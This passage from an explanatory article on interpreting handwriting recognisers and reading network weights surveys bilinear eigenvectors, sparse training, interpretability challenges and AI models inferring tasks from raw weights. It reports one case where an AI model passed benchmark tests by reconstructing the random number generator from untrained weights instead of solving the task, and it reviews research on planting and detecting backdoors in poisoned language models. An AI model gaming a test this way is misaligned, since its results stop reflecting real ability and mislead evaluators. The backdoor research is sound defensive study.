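Networks trained from different random starts learned similar pictures. Pearce and his co-authors trained five networks at each of six sizes, with model dimensions from 30 to 1,000. They compared the pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two pictures that differ only in brightness and 0 for two that have nothing in common. For the most important eigenvector, the similarity across runs was between 0.8 and 0.9, and was generally higher for larger networks.

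Two pictures of 784 independent random pixels would typically have a similarity of about 0.04. Smooth pictures with most of their contrast in the middle would resemble each other more than that by chance, so the true baseline is higher, but probably not close to 0.8. The earlier paper also compared networks of different sizes. The best match between a network of dimension 300 and one of dimension 30 had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.6, although the researchers thought such pairs could still look alike.

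Abohwo and Mosen repeated the analysis with a modified function that behaves like a square over a limited range. On MNIST, the most important eigenvectors matched those of a bilinear network with a similarity of at least 0.95, and none of the eigenvectors compared had a similarity below 0.5. This suggests that the strokes don't depend on the exact form of the layer. But the eigenvectors no longer reproduce the scores exactly, so the pictures lose the main advantage of the bilinear version.

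### How noise changes the pictures

The clean pictures depend heavily on training with noise. Pearce and his co-authors added Gaussian noise to every training image and compared five strengths, on a scale where an average digit measures about 0.3. The strongest noise, at 1, distorts a digit badly but leaves it recognisable.

| Noise during training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.6% |
| Weakest | 98.1% |
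| Second weakest | 98.1% |
| Second strongest | 97.8% |
| Strongest (1) | 97.2% |

More noise made the main eigenvectors look more like digits. A little noise also improved accuracy, but the network with the strongest noise, which had the most digit-like eigenvectors, was less accurate than the one with none.

The paper's account of the eigenvalues is inconsistent. According to the main text, noise leaves fewer large eigenvalues. But in an appendix, the effective number of eigenvalues (the square of the sum of their sizes, divided by the sum of their squares) increases with noise. Weight decay reduces this number but has little effect on the pictures themselves. The measurement is the better guide, so noise seems to give cleaner pictures but more of them.

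Dropout made no visible difference, even when it switched off more than half of the units. Hinton and his co-authors, by contrast, got stroke-like weight images from dropout in ReLU networks. Pearce and his co-authors suspect that dropout might matter more in larger networks. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels gave smoother pictures, but it also split features, so the same pattern appeared in several eigenvectors at different positions.

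### Overfitting to the border

When the network was trained without noise, the main eigenvectors had large values at scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and his co-authors interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the network had learned chance details of the training images instead of general features of digits. Adding noise removed these values, but shifting, rotating or blurring the training images didn't. In the earlier paper, adding noise between the layers also removed such values and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well made the pictures cleaner still, but lowered accuracy back to 98.05%.

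To check that the border pixels affect predictions, the researchers built a mask, a pattern to add to an input image. They confined it to outer pixels that have ink in fewer than 1% of images, and computed it from the eigenvectors without running the network. Adding the mask to digits reduced accuracy more than adding a version with its pixels randomly shuffled. It also made the network predict the researchers' target digit more often.

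Here a weight picture led to a prediction about behaviour that ordinary test images would hardly reveal. The experiment shows that the border weights matter, but it doesn't show where they came from, because weights left over from the random start would have the same effect as weights fitted to a few stray marks. In either case, a mark near the edge of a scanned form could change the recogniser's answer.

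### A pattern that shifts predictions to 3 without looking like a 3

The researchers made another mask for a network trained with noise, using an eigenvector that clearly resembles a 3. The mask, which covered the whole image, again lowered accuracy more than a shuffled version did and pushed predictions towards 3, but it didn't look like a 3.

The pictures for different digits overlap, so adding a 3-shaped pattern to an image would also activate eigenvectors for other digits, such as 8. Pearce and his co-authors therefore looked for a pattern that activates one eigenvector without activating the other important ones. They calculated it with the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of dividing by a matrix.

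Suppose the images have two pixels, the picture for 3 is (1, 0) and the picture for 8 is (0.8, 0.6). Adding (1, 0) to the input raises the weighted sum for 3 by 1, but it also raises the sum for 8 by 0.8. Adding (1, −1.33) instead raises the sum for 3 by 1 and leaves the sum for 8 unchanged, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.33 is 0. Ignoring sign, this pattern's larger value is on the second pixel, where the picture for 3 is blank.

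The experiment shows that inputs that don't resemble a 3 can still push the answer towards 3, even when the picture shows a clean 3. An accurate picture of what the network looks for therefore doesn't show everything that will trigger it. The researchers connect this result to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give the wrong answer.

### Limits of the decomposition

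The method needs an output direction, or combination of the layer's outputs, whose meaning is already known. In a shallow digit recogniser, the ten scores provide these directions. In the middle of a deep network, nobody knows in advance which combinations are meaningful. For language models, Pearce and his co-authors took the directions from a second network trained on activations, so the analysis depends on that network's training data.

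The researchers also tried a decomposition that finds the output directions itself. On MNIST, the most important direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. They judged these pictures no easier to interpret than the ones for individual digits, though the approach might be more useful with many more classes.

Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to each other, so they may not match the features a network uses, which can overlap. Suppose a score is the sum of two squared stroke detectors, with the overlapping patterns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The matrix has the rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), and its eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The eigenvectors are (0.95, 0.32), a blend of the two strokes, and (0.32, −0.95), the difference between them. Neither is one of the original strokes, even though the decomposition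 reproduces every score. The two eigenvectors for the top stroke of the 5 could have arisen in a similar way.

An eigenvector doesn't necessarily have a single meaning either. In the earlier paper, the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 seems to show 1s that slant one way in blue and 1s that slant the other way in red. Either kind activates it because of the squaring. If each MNIST digit filled only one quarter of the image, the researchers would expect a single picture to contain unrelated features for all four quarters.

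Adding layers makes the exact method impractical. In a network with two bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the second layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the first, so a model dimension of 300 gives 90,000 first-layer pictures per digit. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that the second layer of their two-layer digit network usually had only one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue per digit. For the digit 6, sharp lines typical of a 6 raised the score, while vague 6-like shapes lowered it. The researchers suggest that the network uses the vague shapes to reject digits that merely resemble a 6.

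Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found an approach that requires less computation for a network with three bilinear layers. They used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that they describe as a harder version of MNIST. Their method ranks the dimensions at every layer together, and removing about 70% of them didn't reduce accuracy. The early layers were nearly linear, so the researchers could trace the final layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. These pictures are approximate because the tracing ignores the small non-linear part.

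The network was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network of the same depth. For one 3 that looked rather like a 9, the strongest feature favoured 9, but many weaker features counted against 9 and together led the network to answer 3. So the few largest pictures can be enough for average accuracy and still give the wrong explanation of a borderline case.

All these results require a bilinear network. Pearce and his co-authors showed that further training can convert an existing language model with 1.1 billion parameters into a bilinear one, with slightly higher error. For a digit recogniser, it would be easier to train a new network. In both cases, the pictures describe the new network, so anyone using them to explain the old one would still have to show that the two behave alike.

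### Splitting the weights of ordinary networks

Parameter decomposition, a family of methods that began in 2025 with *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, works on networks with ordinary non-linear functions. It writes a network's weights as a sum of many components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements for these components: they must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple.

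The methods differ mainly in how they decide which components are needed for a given input. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, the first method used gradients to estimate each component's importance and kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. The second trains a separate function to predict importance, and splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one pattern from the layer's input and write one pattern to its output. In the first layer of a handwriting recogniser, the pattern each piece reads would be a 28 by 28 picture.

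Two components can seem unnecessary because they cancel each other out, so removing both changes nothing, even though removing only one would. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary components whose removal does the most damage, and train the decomposition to withstand those removals.

The researchers applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components remained in use, and on average, 205 of them mattered for any one word or word fragment. The researchers could interpret many of the components, and they edited some by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

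The decomposition is only partly faithful to the original model. Keeping only the components judged important for each input raised the error from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached an error of 3.02 after 8% of its training. The decomposition held up fairly well when the search for damaging removals ran for 20 steps, but failed badly when it ran for 160.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone don't determine the right decomposition, because a matrix can usually be written as the sum of many different sets of components. Their method uses activations to choose among them, so it needs data as well as weights. They tested it on single weight matrices from three larger language models. In one test, a language model saw four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and had to pick out the odd one.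 For components from Google's Gemma-2-2B, it was right 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with the method of Bushnaq and his co-authors.

### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network with very few nonzero weights, so that there are fewer to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with language models for Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

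The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could still do a given simple task. Across 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall error. One circuit, which closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, had only nine connections. Removing only the circuits severely harmed performance, so the models did depend on them.

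As with the border pixels, reading the weights of one circuit let researchers predict a failure. The model determined whether to close one or two brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and his co-authors reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and when they ran the model, it did make mistakes on longer lists.

Even a small circuit can contain weights that are hard to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and asked a language model to describe the texts on which each removal changed the predictions. They counted a description only if it also worked reliably on new text.

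| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no reliable description of this kind. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, sparse training still takes far more computing power than ordinary training, and models are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

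None of these experiments with parameter decomposition or weight-sparse transformers used a handwriting recogniser. The limits on size would hardly matter for a network like 3Blue1Brown's, which has only 13,002 parameters. Keeping one first-layer weight in 20 would leave each unit connected to about 39 of the 784 pixels, few enough to inspect one by one. But neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together, so training could keep the weight for one and drop the weight for the next almost arbitrarily.

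## Tests of whether a reader can tell what a network learned from its weights

People who interpret weights usually know the network's task beforehand, so they can easily find a stroke or a loop where they expect one. In a stricter test, an experimenter who knows what the network learned gives a reader only the weights, then checks the reader's answer. The reader can be a person or an AI model.

A right answer proves little if the reader could have guessed it. Anyone told that a network has 784 inputs and ten outputs would guess MNIST without looking at the weights. Experimenters therefore add controls. One is to shuffle the weights, which keeps their number and sizes but destroys what the network learned, so a reader who still gives the right answer must be guessing. Another is to change the order of the outputs, which does not affect the network's accuracy but means that a reader who relies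 on a remembered list of classes will get the names wrong.

### A hidden rule for MNIST images

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a public challenge. He made up a rule that divided the MNIST images into two classes of about equal size, and trained a small convolutional network to apply it. Contestants had to recover the rule and explain how the network computed it. They received the network, the MNIST images without Casper's labels, and four hints: there were two classes, the network was right on 95.58% of the test images, the rule fitted into one sentence, and a certain picture of a handwritten 1 might help.

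Casper later gave the answer in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The rule adds up the absolute pixel differences between an image and that particular 1. Images with a small or large total belong to class 1, and images with a medium total belong to class 0.

In the winning solution, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) first ran the MNIST images through the network and recorded the activations of the 200 units in its last hidden layer. They plotted the images along the two directions in which these activations varied most. The images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms. They then used feature visualisation to find an input that strongly excited each unit. Some of these inputs looked like a 1 and others like its negative, with ink everywhere except on the 1. The picture from the hint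 lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the other arm.

They used the weights for only one step, subtracting the output weights for class 0 from those for class 1. The differences showed which way each hidden unit pushed the answer. Every unit with a noticeable effect pushed towards class 1, which suggested that class 0 was everything else.

By trial and error, they arrived at a formula:

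s = x · (c − ½)

Here x is the image and c is the 1 from the hint. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an image belongs to class 0 if s is between about −68 and −30, and otherwise to class 1. The formula matched the network's answer on 96.2% of the images.

This is nearly the same as Casper's rule, though it looks different. Where the 1 is blank, the difference between the two pixels is x, and where it has full ink, the difference is 1 − x. Both equal c − 2x(c − ½), where c is the value of the 1's pixel, so the total difference over all pixels is the amount of ink in the 1 minus 2s. The match isn't exact because some of the 1's pixels are grey.

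The formula also shows how odd the classes are. The score s is the ink that falls on the 1, minus half of all the ink in the image. Three invented images show the effect.

| Image | Total ink | Ink that falls on the 1 | Score s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin 1 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Average 4 | 100 | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Thick 0 | 160 | 5 | −75 | 1 |

Thick 0s and thin 1s thus end up in the same class, which few people would guess from looking at the digits.

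Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their explanation by changing activations. They counted 48 units that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. Setting units to zero gave confusing results because the 31 units rest below zero, so this raised their values and pushed almost every image into class 1. They then set each unit to its lowest value in the dataset. For images that resembled the negative, switching off the 31 units reduced agreement with the original answers to about 50%, the level of guessing, while switching off the 48 made little difference. For images that resembled the 1, the effects were reversed.

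A harder test, called causal scrubbing, replaced each unit's activation with its activation on another image that should be equivalent if the explanation being tested was right. With all 200 units replaced at once, 93 to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

These tests are strong evidence that the explanation is right, but weaker evidence that people can read weights, since the solution also depended on the images, the activations and the hint. Casper regretted including the picture because it let one contestant find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. He was confident that the winners would have managed without the picture. Several other contestants got stuck.

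Casper's second challenge used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but argued that nobody could feasibly use it to recover the rule that had labelled the training data. Casper accepted this because the network seemed to label each pair by its similarity to nearby pairs instead of applying the rule. A reader can therefore understand a network well and still be unable to name the rule behind its training labels, because the network may not have learned it.

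### The same rule in a bilinear network

Pearce and colleagues recovered the MNIST rule without images, activations or a hint. They trained a bilinear network on a version of the task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs into eigenvectors. Only one had a large eigenvalue. Plotted as an image, it showed the target 1 in one colour and the area around it in the other, and it was enough on its own to do the task. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit chance details of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

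The task suits a bilinear network unusually well. The network squares the match between the image and the eigenvector, and the square is large when the match is strongly positive or strongly negative and small when it is near zero, as the rule requires. The network also needed biases to put the boundary between the classes in the right place.

The researchers already knew the rule from the published solution, and they note that their method doesn't work on Casper's original network. Their result is good evidence that a suitable network can store the rule in a legible form. Showing that the picture is enough to find the rule would require a test with readers who didn't already know it.

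### Naming a game from 17,253 numbers

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, could tell what a small network had learned to do by reading its raw weights. The MIT researchers gave Astra the 17,253 weights and biases of a network that plays a simple video game, and no tools. Astra answered "Breakout" with 99% confidence. The evidence consisted of four game networks and three networks that draw shapes, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Weight-Space Programming*, and Astra named all seven correctly.

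The first layer of these game networks is unusually easy to interpret because each weight belongs to a known square on the board and a known input channel. The board has 10 by 10 squares, and the five channels represent the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The prompt includes these labels. The 500 inputs connect to 32 hidden units, so the first layer has 16,000 weights, or 93% of the network's parameters.

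A day later, Goedecke (2026) replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that three lines of Python can turn this layer into a heatmap. For each square and channel, the program takes the 32 weights from that input to the hidden units, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. With only two hidden units, weights of 3 and −4 would give √(9 + 16) = 5. The heatmap shows how strongly all the hidden units together depend on each input, whereas a weight image shows what feeds one hidden unit. Reordering the units doesn't change the heatmap, but the heatmap doesn't show the signs of the weights.

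The maps mostly show where objects appeared during training, because the weights for always-empty squares stay small. In Breakout, the agent's channel has a row at the bottom, where the paddle moves. In Pong it has a column, and in Pac-Man it has the corridors of the maze. Goedecke expected that people could name at least three of the four games from the unlabelled maps, but he didn't test this on people. A commenter disagreed, which Goedecke attributed to unfamiliarity with such games. His heatmaps do show that a simple summary of the first layer contains much of the information, so someone can identify a game without understanding the later layers.

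The networks that draw shapes are similar, except that their easily read weights are in the last layer. Each hidden unit has one outgoing weight per pixel there, and an image of these weights roughly shows the shape. Maier adds that Astra described outlines, although the networks draw filled shapes.

Astra had mixed results with language models, whose weights have no such layout. It correctly named the training language of three small models in all six attempts, but its confidence was only 48 to 62% with three languages to choose from. It also found every unit that copies earlier text, using a method that human researchers had published. It failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two language models flattered its users.

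### The shuffled-weight control

Goworek and colleagues repeated the game experiment with several AI models. They showed each of the two strongest models four networks, three times each, and both models named the game correctly every time. When they shuffled the weights within each layer's table, neither model did better than chance.

| AI model | Correct with trained weights | Correct with shuffled weights |
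|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 | Chance level |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 | Chance level |
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 | 17 of 116 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (games and shapes) | 11 of 28 | 4 of 14 |

The shuffled-weight control matters most for the weaker models. DeepSeek was right 39% of the time on the original weights and 29% of the time on shuffled ones, so the 39% is weak evidence that it can read weights. It also answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

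For Astra and Opus, the control rules out guessing from the prompt or from the general size of the weights. It can't show how much of the network they understood, because shuffling also erases the layout that the heatmap displays. The twelve runs used only four networks, so they are not twelve independent cases. They show that the answers are repeatable, but not how often Astra would succeed on other games.

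### New games: layout without mechanics

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original experiment to separate layout from understanding. In the first, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. The second is Whac-A-Mole, in which the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. In the third, the agent moves along the middle row and fires up or down. Astra read each network three times.

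| Game | Layout that Astra found | Mechanics that Astra missed | Astra's name for the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Moving hazards, and a goal on the bottom row | The ship fires the hazards | Frogger (3 of 3) |
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a square, some of them dangerous | "Do nothing" hits the mole | Whac-A-Mole (3 of 3) |
| Shooter | Targets above and below an agent confined to one row | Missed shots return from the other side of the screen | A shooting gallery (1 of 3), a game like Asterix (2 of 3) |

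Astra was clearly reading the layout. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for less time, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six, although it called the game a treasure hunt.

Astra's mistake about hitting moles resembles one people can make with weight images. The "do nothing" action had the lowest bias, so Astra concluded that the agent avoids it. But a low bias means only that the action needs strong support from the inputs, which a mole under the agent could provide.

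Astra got further in one of its three runs on the shooter game. It reasoned that an agent that never leaves its row must be using "up" and "down" for something other than moving, and suggested with 64% confidence that they fire shots. In the other two runs, it mistook the targets for things to catch.

Some of what Astra missed may not be in the weights. A network stores which action to take in each situation, while the game's program determines what that action does. A reader can only infer the rules from those choices, and a rule that hardly affects them may leave no trace. Asking the reader which action the network will choose on a given board would be fairer and easier to score.

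AI models can read a network's weights very well when the network has an explicit design. Astra had written a Breakout network, and Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate it into ordinary code. The models could use Python to analyse the weights but could not run the network. Both of the resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The networks that Astra misread, by contrast, had been trained in the ordinary way.

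### Japanese characters mistaken for digits

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained convolutional image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights as text. Opus had no tools and no list of classes. Convolutional networks are harder to interpret because their kernels have no fixed position on the image, so the first-layer weights don't show where things are.

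Two of the networks recognised handwritten Japanese characters from KMNIST, a dataset with the same format as MNIST, with about 98% accuracy. Opus classified both as trained on MNIST digits, with 80% confidence for one and 85% for the other.

Opus worked out that the images were grey, even though the prompt described the input as a colour image. In a grey image the three colour channels are identical, so their weights receive the same gradients and can differ only because of their random starting values. The software's default settings limit that difference to 0.385, and the largest differences in the two networks were 0.367 and 0.345. This is good evidence that the images were grey, but not proof, because two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed just below the limit.

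Opus then inferred a dark background with thin strokes, and chose MNIST over KMNIST partly because of how bright it estimated the background to be. Ahmed's preparation of the images had moved the background's brightness closer to MNIST's, so the test was slightly unfair. When he asked what the images showed, without asking for the name of a well-known dataset, Opus again described grey strokes and called them digits. It got none of the ten classes right, although it reported 65% confidence in its class names. This second prompt produced only one answer about KMNIST, because the run on another network ended without an answer.

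### The reordered-label control

Opus did much better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It named the dataset, and under the revised prompt it named all ten classes in the right order. Ahmed changed the order of one network's outputs to find out where the names came from. In a separate control, he shuffled its weights.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Opus's answer | Confidence |
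|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Reordered outputs | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Shuffled weights | 7.8% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |

The vehicles are normally outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, but Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus correctly found that these four belonged together, which it could only have learned from the weights. But it gave them the names of the animals that normally have those numbers, so it mislabelled cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly.

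With the shuffled weights, Opus correctly reported that the division into vehicles and animals was missing. It wrote that it chose CIFAR-10 partly because the dataset is so common, but still claimed that the weights suggested natural colour images.

Opus made the same kind of mistake with a network trained on satellite pictures. It found a feature that responds to green and correctly traced it to one output. That output stood for trees, but Opus called it "frog", a CIFAR-10 class. The network was 99.6% accurate, so poor training can't explain the error.

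This problem would affect a linear digit recogniser less, because the template for 7 looks roughly like a 7 whichever output it belongs to. In a convolutional recogniser, the reader would have to trace an output back through several layers to find which shape it stands for. Ahmed ran each of the two controls once, and only on CIFAR-10, so they don't show how Opus would do with a reordered digit recogniser. He also notes that following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader.

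### Readers with tools

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) removed that last obstacle by letting AI models analyse weights with numerical software, though they could not run the networks. The ten reading tasks included identifying the environment in which a small controller was trained and working out what later training had taught a language model. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. These scores are lower bounds because any run that an automatic check flagged as suspicious counted as zero.

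Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, distinguished between questions whose answers are fully determined by the weights and questions that depend on real data. They gave Astra Python and up to 50 runs of each network. Astra passed all 448 tests of the first kind, including 40 reading tests. In one set, a network contained six counters, and Astra had to work out how many steps each output would take to repeat, a number that could exceed 10 trillion. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and calculated the answer without running the network.

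Astra passed only 65 of 126 reading tests that depended on photographs it had not seen. The hardest ones resemble Ahmed's reordered-label control. In these, Astra received a classifier for 12 breeds of pet with its outputs in random order, and had to identify which breed each output represented. It passed 2 of 12 tests when given three or fewer of the names. It matched breeds to outputs by the similarity of their weights, and confusing one pair of similar-looking breeds was enough to fail a test.

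In an early version of this task, Astra passed four of five tests without recognising breeds. Training had left some weights at their random starting values, as it does at the corners of an MNIST weight image. From these weights, Astra could reconstruct the random number generator that had produced them and then read off the hidden answers. After the researchers rebuilt the task, Astra passed none of the five tests.

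The limits found in these tests may not last long. On 30 tests drawn from Astra's worst results across all kinds of task, Astra passed 43% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 97%. In the 15 tests that depended on unseen photographs, the successor was right in 14 and Astra in one. A better reader with the same tools could therefore find some of the information that Astra missed.

### A language model trained to read weights

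The models in these experiments were general-purpose. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters specifically to read weights, which it takes in directly as numbers rather than as text. The networks it reads are toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Each training step used a different one, so the model could not memorise them.

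The language model's first task was to predict a network's output for a given input. When it had to work through one block of the network in a single pass, its accuracy levelled off at 45%. A classifier that ignored the block's weights reached 45.1%, so the language model had apparently learned to ignore them too. Like shuffling, this comparison shows how accurate a reader can be without the weights.

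The researchers solved the problem by having the language model multiply by one table of weights at a time, while ordinary code carried out the steps in between. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. This is a precise way to read weights, but it amounts to running the network by hand. It gives the answer for one input at a time and doesn't describe what the network learned.

### Hidden faults

An auditor would most like to find faults that ordinary tests miss, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when a certain mark or phrase is present. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg drew the first-layer kernels of digit recognisers with a backdoor and found some that seemed dedicated to detecting the mark. However, they already knew what the mark was. Someone who didn't would have to recognise a suspicious kernel among others that are also hard to interpret.

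Kabra and colleagues tested whether their language model could detect backdoors that were not in its training data. They trained it to answer questions about harmless faults, such as units that are never active, and then gave it 50 normal networks and 50 with a backdoor. It reached an AUROC of 0.93, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen network with a backdoor as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one 93% of the time. With a wider range of backdoors, the AUROC fell to 0.81.

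Even with a score of 0.93, the method would raise many false alarms. At one setting, it caught 94% of the backdoors but also flagged 20% of the normal networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them and 198 normal ones. The researchers also say that it detects statistical traces of a backdoor, not the mechanism itself. Earlier training to simulate networks made the model worse at this task, lowering the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73.

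Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models as text, with no way to run code, and told it that one was poisoned, meaning that harmful training examples had given it a backdoor. They also asked it to compare adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The last column shows how often tossing a coin for every answer would do at least as well.

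| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter with an openly malicious personality | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | About 73% |

Astra never identified the phrase that triggers a backdoor, or what the poisoned models and malicious adapters did. In the ten successful runs, it noticed that the weights for some rarely used symbols had changed in one model but not in the other, and concluded that those symbols were the trigger. The researchers think the changes came from the gibberish the model had learned to produce. All ten runs compared the same two models, so they show a repeatable result for only one case. A real auditor also would not know in advance that exactly one of two models was faulty.

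Better readers may do better, but no practical method of inspecting weights can guarantee finding every backdoor in every network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot feasibly be found, even by someone who has all the weights. The proof applies to particular kinds of network and relies on widely accepted cryptographic assumptions. It doesn't show that backdoors in ordinary digit recognisers are undetectable, and the kernels in *BadNets* suggest that some are easy to see for a reader who knows what to look for.

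## How weight images compare with other ways of examining a recogniser

When a recogniser with no hidden layers reads a handwritten 4 as a 9, its templates and biases fully explain the error. We subtract the template for 4 from the template for 9, multiply the difference by the image pixel by pixel, and add up the products within each stroke. The stem might contribute +2.0, the left arm −0.5 and the cross-bar −1.0, and the difference between the biases might add +0.3. The total is 0.8, so the network gives 9 a probability about 2.2 times that of 4, mainly because of the stem.

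When a network has hidden layers, the weight images alone no longer provide such a list. Researchers then use methods that run the network, each suited to a slightly different question about the same handwritten 4.

### One linear unit, one picture

For a single unit that computes z = w · x + b, two of the most popular methods return the weight image. Feature visualisation looks for the input that makes a unit respond most strongly. Among all inputs of length r, the weighted sum is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights:

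x = r w / |w|

The strongest input is therefore the weight image at a different brightness. A simple saliency map shows the gradient of the unit's output with respect to the pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that for this unit the gradient equals the weights, w, whatever the input.

Feature visualisation can lose information that the weight image contains, even for the nine-pixel stroke detector, whose weights are 2 in the middle row and −1 elsewhere. The strongest input of length 1 has 0.47 in the middle row and −0.24 elsewhere, but real pixels can't be negative. If every pixel has to lie between 0 and 1, the strongest input is a middle stroke on a blank background, and a viewer can't tell whether the outer weights are −1 or 0.

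Once a network has hidden layers, the methods produce different pictures, because a pixel's effect depends on which units are active. An example is the two-pixel edge detector from the earlier sections, which outputs the difference in brightness between the pixels.

| Method | Result for the edge detector |
|---|---|
| Weight images | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| Strongest input, pixels between 0 and 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on where the search starts |
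| Gradient at the input (1, 0.8) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient at the input (0.8, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Blanking pixel 1 at the input (1, 0.8) | Output rises from 0.2 to 0.8 |

All five results are correct. The gradient at (1, 0.8) is positive for pixel 1, which suggests that its ink supports the output, yet deleting that ink makes the output four times as large. Both results can be true because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in the ink, not of removing it completely.

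### Feature visualisation

To make a feature visualisation, a program usually starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation h of the chosen unit:

x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

Here η is the step size. Most versions add a penalty or a small random shift to keep the picture smooth. The method needs the weights to compute the gradient, but it needs no images.

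Visualising the output for 9 would give the same picture for every 4, so although we could compare it with the misread 4 by eye, it can't show what is special about that 4. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) add the more general reservation that knowing which inputs maximise a function reveals little about its values elsewhere. For example, the stroke detector has the same strongest input with a bias of −3 as with a bias of +3, although with +3 it is active on almost every image.

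The best-documented failure is in feature visualisation, which can produce inputs that look nothing like the training data. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations unrelated to its behaviour on ordinary images. They also compared which units become active in unaltered networks, and found that visualisations are processed along largely different paths from natural images of the same class. The second result matters more for a recogniser nobody has tampered with. They studied large networks for photographs, so the gap may be smaller for digits, and feature visualisation did help to solve Casper's MNIST challenge.

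### Saliency maps

A saliency map is computed from the weights and the one image being examined. For the misread 4, the natural choice is the gradient of the score for 9 minus the score for 4. It shows which pixels would change this difference fastest if they became slightly brighter.

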